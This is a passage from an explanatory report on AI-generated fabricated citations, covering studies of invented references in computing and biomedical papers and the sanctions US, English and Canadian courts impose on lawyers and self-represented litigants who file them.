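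Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared papers from four supercomputing conferences in 2021, before ChatGPT, and in 2025. They found no citations with invented or heavily reworded titles in the 2021 papers, but 38 in the 2025 papers, spread across 13 of 353 papers. They also found 46 citations that got most of the authors' names wrong, all in 2025 papers.

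The comparison with 2021 uses a different method from Zhao and colleagues' and supports their result. Bienz and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't prove that a language model wrote any particular title.

### Past moderators and peer reviewers

Most invented references survive the checks a paper goes through. Moderators at arXiv, who use automated screening tools, reject papers for many reasons but don't systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 rejected papers and found that, by August 2025, 2.2% of the references in them were invented, several times the rate in accepted papers. But they estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv still got through.

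Peer review removes few of the rest. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. The true share of invented references that survive could be somewhat lower, because some unmatched references are real works missing from the databases, and authors have no reason to delete those.

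A journal's standing offers limited protection against invented references. In PubMed Central, they were much more common in the least influential tenth of journals and much rarer in the most influential tenth. Among the rest, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

### Disclosure, correction or punishment

Scientific publishers first responded with rules on disclosure. ACM and IEEE, societies that publish much of the research in computing, have issued guidelines on using AI in papers. All four conferences that Bienz and colleagues studied required authors to report AI use. None of the papers, including the 13 with false citations, reported using AI to produce citations. In another paper, a web address in a reference ended with a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links, but the authors had acknowledged using AI only for grammar.

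Researchers disagree about how to respond. Bienz and colleagues suggest that conferences could reject without review any paper with invented citations, or treat such citations as misconduct as serious as fabricating data. Authors might also have to supply a DOI or a copy of any work that is hard to find.

Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties. They point out that an author can copy a false reference from a database without using AI, and that the affected papers were accepted for their substance. They propose adding a reference check to the software that authors in the field already run before submitting, and having authors publish corrections when a false reference gets through.

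Automatically rejecting every paper flagged by tools like these would be unfair. Nine out of ten papers that Sakai and colleagues' software flagged turned out to be sound. Among papers with one flagged reference, only 5% had a false one, compared with 61% of those with four. Someone has to check the flagged references before anyone accuses an author. Bienz and colleagues' software usually leaves 5 to 10 references per paper to check by hand, which an author can do far more easily than a reviewer.

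A check before submission would also make stricter rules fairer, because an author who was warned about a reference and submitted it anyway couldn't blame a faulty database.

### Why people don't look

Before language models, a complete reference was some evidence of care, because someone had usually copied the volume and page numbers from the work itself or from another list. A model produces these details just as easily for an invented work, so they no longer indicate that anyone has seen the work cited. Schwartz told the court that the invented cases had seemed reliable because they had proper captions, judges from the right courts and detailed facts.

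Knowing about the problem doesn't reliably protect people from it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that a book about AI and truth contained several invented or misattributed quotations, and that a reporter who covered AI lost his job over quotations a model had made up.

False references are also hard to find by sampling. If one of a paper's 40 references is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 12.5% chance of finding it. If three are invented, the chance of finding at least one is only about 34%. Reading through the list helps only if the reviewer knows the literature well enough to be surprised by a title.

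Checking every reference takes many hours for each affected paper found. If 3.7% of papers are affected, as at EMNLP, a reviewer would have to check about 27 papers, with more than 1,100 references, to find one. At a minute per reference, that is about 19 hours. Reviewers for these conferences already assess papers on unfamiliar topics in a few weeks, and a late review can lead the organisers to reject the reviewer's own submission.

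Each person can also assume that someone else has checked the sources. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, and co-authors often rely on whoever compiled the reference list. A reviewer may reasonably expect the authors to have read what they cite, and later readers may expect the reviewer to have noticed if the authors hadn't.

Courts have a safeguard that journals lack, because an opponent in court benefits from finding a false citation, while a journal reviewer gains little. Avianca's lawyers challenged the invented cases two weeks after LoDuca filed them. The safeguard is weaker when the opponent has no lawyer or can't afford a thorough check.

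Authors and lawyers use AI to save time, but Axios notes that checking its output can use up the hours saved. A lawyer who gets ten cases from ChatGPT in a minute may need an afternoon to read them.

Software can do the simplest part of checking citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson inserted errors into excerpts from real legal briefs and had GPT-5 check the citations with access to legal databases and the web. It caught every non-existent case and 97% of the names that didn't match their citations, but only 18% of wrong page references within a case, mainly because free databases often omit the official page numbers. Many American decisions are available only through paid services, which makes citations hardest to check for the people who can least afford a lawyer.

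The databases themselves are becoming less reliable. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent 2024 conference paper, "Distraction-based attack prompts". At least two published papers cite it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries, which Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them, so an author who searches for one of these titles will find it.

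## What courts do about fabricated citations

An American lawyer who cites an invented case in a court filing usually breaks rules that are much older than ChatGPT. Under the main one, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a paper in a federal civil case certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. They must have reached that view after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

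In February 2026, Judge Failla wrote in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, following an earlier appeals ruling, that this inquiry means at least reading the decisions cited. An invented decision isn't existing law, and a lawyer who cites one can't have read it.

State rules of professional conduct add duties of competence and candour. New York's candour rule forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of law or leaving one uncorrected. A lawyer who cited an invented case by mistake can therefore break the rule later by failing to correct it after an opponent points it out.

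These rules have gaps. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), in the Northern District of Alabama, lawyers for a former head of the state's prisons had filed two motions containing five false citations from ChatGPT. Rule 11 did not apply because both motions concerned discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Alabama's candour rule covers only statements that a lawyer knows to be false, and none of the lawyers had checked the citations. The judge relied instead on a federal court's inherent power to discipline lawyers who appear before it. Using that power requires bad faith or its equivalent, and the judge found that repeatedly failing to check citations was equivalent to bad faith.

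Courts differ on how much fault Rule 11 itself requires. In New York, a judge who raises the matter without a request from the other side must find bad faith. The Alabama judge read the rule as setting an objective standard. The difference matters less in practice because a judge can infer bad faith from a lawyer ignoring warnings or avoiding an obvious check.

### "The software invented it"

Rule 11 concerns what the signer did before filing, so it makes little difference whether a false citation came from a chatbot or a colleague. Either way, the signer would have discovered the error by looking up the case.

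Judges have also stopped accepting lawyers' claims that they didn't know about the risk. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in the Northern District of Mississippi, the lawyer Kathleen Wilson said she hadn't known that AI could invent cases, but Judge Sharion Aycock didn't believe her. Aycock cited *Fletcher v. Experian*, a 2026 appeals decision holding that ignorance of the risk is certainly no excuse now, if it ever was.

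Steven Feldman, the lawyer in *Flycatcher*, blamed the cost of legal databases. But he testified that he could use Westlaw and Lexis at a bar association library and hadn't had time to go. Judge Failla ruled that a lawyer who can't verify a citation shouldn't use it.

The law firm in *Johnson*, Butler Snow, argued that real cases supported the same legal points as the invented ones. The judge called that "a stroke of pure luck" and did not accept it as a reason to reduce the sanctions. Reducing them would have encouraged lawyers to skip checking citations whenever they felt sure of the law.

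### People without a lawyer

Rule 11 also binds an "unrepresented party", although what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances. Courts often begin with a warning, but they can impose much heavier penalties. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a self-represented man filed an appeal brief in which only two of the 24 cases cited were genuine. The Missouri appeals court dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's legal fees.

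A false citation can do harm even when the person who files it has no lawyer. One decision published by the New York courts concerned a self-represented man who argued that judges excuse procedural mistakes by people without lawyers. The precedent he cited involved only companies, which the judge had to read it to find out. The judge described the man's papers as "riddled with AI generated arguments and incorrect citations".

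Professional discipline doesn't apply to most of the people in Charlotin's American cases, because they represent themselves and have no licence to practise that a court could suspend.

### Warnings, fines and legal fees

The mildest outcome is a warning. In April 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, only admonished an immigration lawyer for a brief that appeared to contain AI hallucinations (Law360, *Attorney Escapes With Admonishment After 7th Circuit Fake Citations*, 2026). Two months later, the same court fined another immigration lawyer $5,000 for two briefs with quotations and citations invented by ChatGPT (Sawicki, *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse*, 2026).

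In April 2025, a New York magistrate judge put the usual fine for fabricated citations at $1,500 to $5,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The largest bills now come from orders to pay the other side's lawyers for time spent on the false citations.

In March 2026, Judge Terry Moorer ordered an Alabama lawyer, Franklin Eaton, to pay $55,597. Eaton had filed several papers with false citations and had not fully corrected them after two orders to explain them. The payment covers the 218.9 hours the defence spent on his misstatements of law, at an average of about $254 an hour. It does not cover Eaton's unpreparedness at trial, which Moorer also criticised. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026) reprints much of the opinion.

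Eaton's case was one of four from the first quarter of 2026 that the UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* singles out:

| Case | Fees owed to the other side | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort* (Eaton) | $55,597 | Reprimand; referral to the state bar |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens* | Over $30,000, plus double costs | $15,000 fine for each lawyer |
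| *Rivera v. Triad Properties* | Over $47,000 | Three-month suspension from the district's courts; removal from the case |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | Over $94,000 | $15,500 fine; dismissal of the clients' claims |

### When the client loses the case

The clients in *Couvrette* lost their claims for good, and in *Flycatcher* a client, Affable Avenue, lost its defence against accusations of trademark infringement. In June 2025, its lawyer, Feldman, filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which didn't exist by his own later count. A lawyer for another defendant noticed and asked him to withdraw it. Feldman asked that lawyer to check his new draft, then falsely claimed to have told the court about the errors.

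Failla ordered Feldman to explain. Feldman's reply included a quotation that he attributed to the *Mata* decision, but it came from a law firm's web article about *Mata*. While waiting for a hearing, he filed another brief that cited another nonexistent case. The case he meant to cite was in the parties' earlier papers, including his own.

Failla entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defence. Judges reserve this for extreme conduct. Failla considered whether Feldman had acted in bad faith, harmed others, shown a pattern of misconduct or corrected his errors, and whether he was likely to repeat them. Every factor counted against him. In October 2026, the judge also ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

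The penalty is open to criticism, because Rule 11 limits sanctions to what deterrence requires and Failla's findings concern Feldman's conduct, not Affable's. The justification is that the law treats a lawyer's acts as the client's own and that warnings had already failed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable could sue Feldman for malpractice, but a suit would help Affable only if Feldman could pay.

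Most of the other courts described here left the client's case alone. But in *O'Shea v. Novak* (2025), a Florida lawyer admitted using AI without checking its output in eight related cases, and the court dismissed the case before it.

### Suspension in Ohio

On 24 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer. *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), from the court's own news service, Court News Ohio, reports that she had cited four nonexistent cases in a suit against the city of Cleveland. When a federal judge ordered her to produce them, she filed 1,395 pages of case law that didn't include any of the four. At a hearing, she offered three other cases whose courts, years or names didn't match her citations, and she didn't admit using AI until the judge asked.

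The federal court fined her $7,500. She agreed to pay $250 a month, but hadn't paid anything by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

The suspension was for more than the invented cases. The complaint covered five client matters, and a couple whose roofing dispute she had mishandled held an unpaid $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. We can't tell how the court would have punished the false citations alone. The unpaid judgment also shows that winning a malpractice claim can be worth little to a client.

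### What happens to lawyers who deny it

In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit suspended two California immigration lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, for six months after they filed briefs with nonexistent cases, false quotations and serious misdescriptions of real decisions. According to ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*, they blamed typing mistakes and repeatedly denied that AI was responsible. The judges found that the lawyers had knowingly or recklessly made false statements at every later step. Varona (2026), in *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*, adds that they hadn't vetted citations supplied by unlicensed brief writers.

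The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. Their clients were seeking asylum, and the Ninth Circuit had already granted their request to review the decision against them.

Courts can be more lenient when a lawyer or firm promptly makes amends. ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees* reports that the firm Gordon Rees voluntarily paid more than $55,000 in legal fees over invented cases. A bankruptcy judge in Alabama then reprimanded the lawyer responsible but declined to sanction the firm. In *Fletcher*, the appeals court said it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

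Lawyers who conceal errors may also have made more of them, so comparing outcomes can't show how much concealment alone increases the penalty. But judges often give concealment as a reason for the penalty, as Castel did in *Mata*. Admitting the facts doesn't guarantee leniency. The lawyers in *Johnson* did so within three days, and the judge still removed three of them from the case.

### Lawyers who sign without reading

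A lawyer from another state usually needs a federal court's permission to appear in a case, and often works with a local lawyer who also signs the papers. Some local lawyers sign without reading them. In *Couvrette*, the court made the local lawyer pay 15% of the fees for failing to participate meaningfully. In Delaware in November 2026, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility.

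In the Mississippi case, *Withers*, the court was harsher on everyone. The case was a contract dispute between a lawyer and the city of Aberdeen over legal fees. The city's filings cited four nonexistent cases, and its opponent's cited two. One of the city's fake cases had a docket number containing the initials of Aycock, the judge hearing the dispute. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer had used AI without checking the results, and a local lawyer had let the filings go out under an electronic signature without reviewing them.

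All four lawyers here learned about the false citations from the judge's order, whereas in *Mata* the opposing lawyers had exposed the invented cases. Quoting another court, Aycock held that the duty to check can't be "outsourced to technology or delegated to co-counsel". In June 2026, she removed all four from the case and barred two from the district's courts for two years, according to Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case*. Both clients lost their lawyers, and the trial set for March had already been cancelled.

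Sharing work inside a firm can cause the same failure. In *Johnson*, William Cranford drafted and signed the motions, and a supervising partner, Matthew Reeves, added the false citations. Cranford corrected typing errors but didn't check the citations, because he didn't usually check authorities that a supervisor had added. The judge reprimanded both men and the head of their group, who had let Cranford use his name. The judge released two colleagues who had no part in the motions. The judge also released the firm, because it had warned its lawyers about AI since 2023 and required them to get permission to use it and to check the results.

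### Invented cases in court orders

Judges can also repeat false citations, especially when they adopt a draft from the winning side. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge's order relied on two nonexistent decisions, apparently because the husband's lawyer had drafted it. The brief defending the order on appeal cited more invented cases. In June 2025, the state's Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

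Bloomberg Government reports that Senator Chuck Grassley criticized two federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, for faulty rulings that they had withdrawn in July 2025. In letters that Grassley released in October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Neither draft ruling had gone through the usual review.

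Fabricated citations are rarer in judges' orders than in lawyers' filings, as far as anyone knows, but they can do more harm there because an order takes effect immediately and other courts may rely on it. Rule 11 doesn't bind judges, so the remedy is usually a correction or an appeal, which the losing party may have to pay for.

### England and Canada

The leading English decision, *Ayinde* (June 2025), dealt with two cases together. In one, a junior barrister representing a homeless man against a London council had cited five nonexistent cases. In the other, a claim for £89 million against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 cited cases didn't exist. The High Court called it extraordinary that the solicitor had relied on his own client's research.

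The barrister denied using AI to write the document. The court concluded that she had either invented the citations deliberately or used AI and lied about it. It held that her conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them, partly because she was very junior and others might have failed to supervise her. Instead, it referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators.

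The judgment set out penalties ranging from a public warning to referral to the police, because deliberately putting false material before a court can be a crime. It also made heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners responsible for preventing such errors, and judges in future cases would ask what they had done. The judge in *Johnson* also looked at what the firm had done, but Rule 11 is aimed mainly at whoever signs the filing.

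Canadian courts use both main kinds of AI rule. The Federal Court requires a declaration when a document contains AI-generated content. Ontario's civil courts require lawyers to certify that every authority cited in their written arguments is authentic, regardless of how they found it.

### Disclosure or verification

American courts are divided in the same way. Some ask whether AI helped write a document, and others ask whether somebody checked it. The Florida Supreme Court chose to require checking in May 2026. Its new rule, as quoted by the UNC Law Library, requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A year earlier, the federal court for the Southern District of Texas issued an order cautioning lawyers and self-represented people against using AI without checking its output.

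Disclosing AI use helps a judge decide which filings to check more closely. But it is hard to define what people must disclose now that legal databases and word processors contain AI. Disclosure may also draw suspicion to careful users while careless ones keep quiet. A disclosure rule exposed none of the false citations that Bienz and colleagues found in computing papers.

A verification rule targets the error itself and applies to citations from any source. Critics can fairly object that Rule 11 already requires verification. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that later decided *Fletcher*, dropped a proposal for a special AI certificate after lawyers made that argument. A specific rule can still help people who have never heard of Rule 11, and one covering discovery motions would close the gap in *Johnson*.

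A rule's wording determines which errors it covers. Florida's rule clearly covers fabricated and corrupted citations, but a lawyer could argue that a real case with the right volume and page is "accurately cited" even if it doesn't support the sentence it's cited for. The Ninth Circuit combined both approaches when it punished Sethi and Rounds. According to *A.I. FLAMEOUT Lawyers Clipped for Hallucination Intoxication*, every lawyer at their firm must file sworn statements for two years, naming any AI tool used and confirming that they checked the citations and quotations.

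### Do sanctions deter?

The judge in *Johnson* thought that small fines and reprimands plainly weren't working, and that a sanction should make the misuse of AI unprofitable. If checking a brief takes three hours, worth $750, and an unchecked brief has a 5% chance of leading to a penalty, a $5,000 fine costs the lawyer an average of $250 per unchecked brief, less than the $750 saved by not checking. A bill like Eaton's costs about $2,800 on average, which makes checking worthwhile. The real probability of a penalty is unknown, but if it is well below 5%, even large penalties may not be enough.

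This calculation assumes that the lawyer knows about the risk. A lawyer who trusts the tool completely will expect no penalty, whatever its size. The calculation also leaves out the damage to the lawyer's reputation, which may matter more than the money.

Some lawyers have repeated the offence after a warning. Feldman did so twice. Kathleen Wilson filed two more papers with invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court in March 2026, two months after Aycock questioned her in person. But lawyers who are caught again attract attention, while those who started checking their citations don't appear in the records.

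The overall numbers don't clearly show whether penalties deter lawyers. The UIC Law Library counts 367 federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026, a much faster rate. But rulings lag behind filings, so many of these lawyers couldn't yet have learned of the latest penalties. Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025) reported that Aycock sanctioned another Mississippi lawyer more than $20,000 in December 2025. The lawyers in *Withers* had already filed their false citations by then.

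Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools for the recent fall in his worldwide count, but heavier sanctions could also have contributed. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would help to separate these causes. Both groups can use the improved models, but only lawyers risk their licences, so a steeper fall among lawyers would suggest that discipline works.

A sanction can compensate opponents even if it deters nobody, but it doesn't give judges their time back. Moorer wrote that the court had spent about as long on Eaton's misstatements as the defence had, so together they spent more than 400 hours on the false citations. Nobody reimbursed the court for its share. In Texas, Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo complained that one of the country's busiest courts had few resources for "ferreting out erroneous AI citations". The only real case in the brief before her was one the opposing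 lawyer had supplied.

Raising the chance of detection may therefore work better than raising fines. A court could automatically check the citations in each filing when it arrives and return any filing with citations the software can't find. The filer would then have to produce those cases before a judge or an opponent spent time on them. A person would still have to review disputed results and read the cases to find any that the filer had misdescribed.
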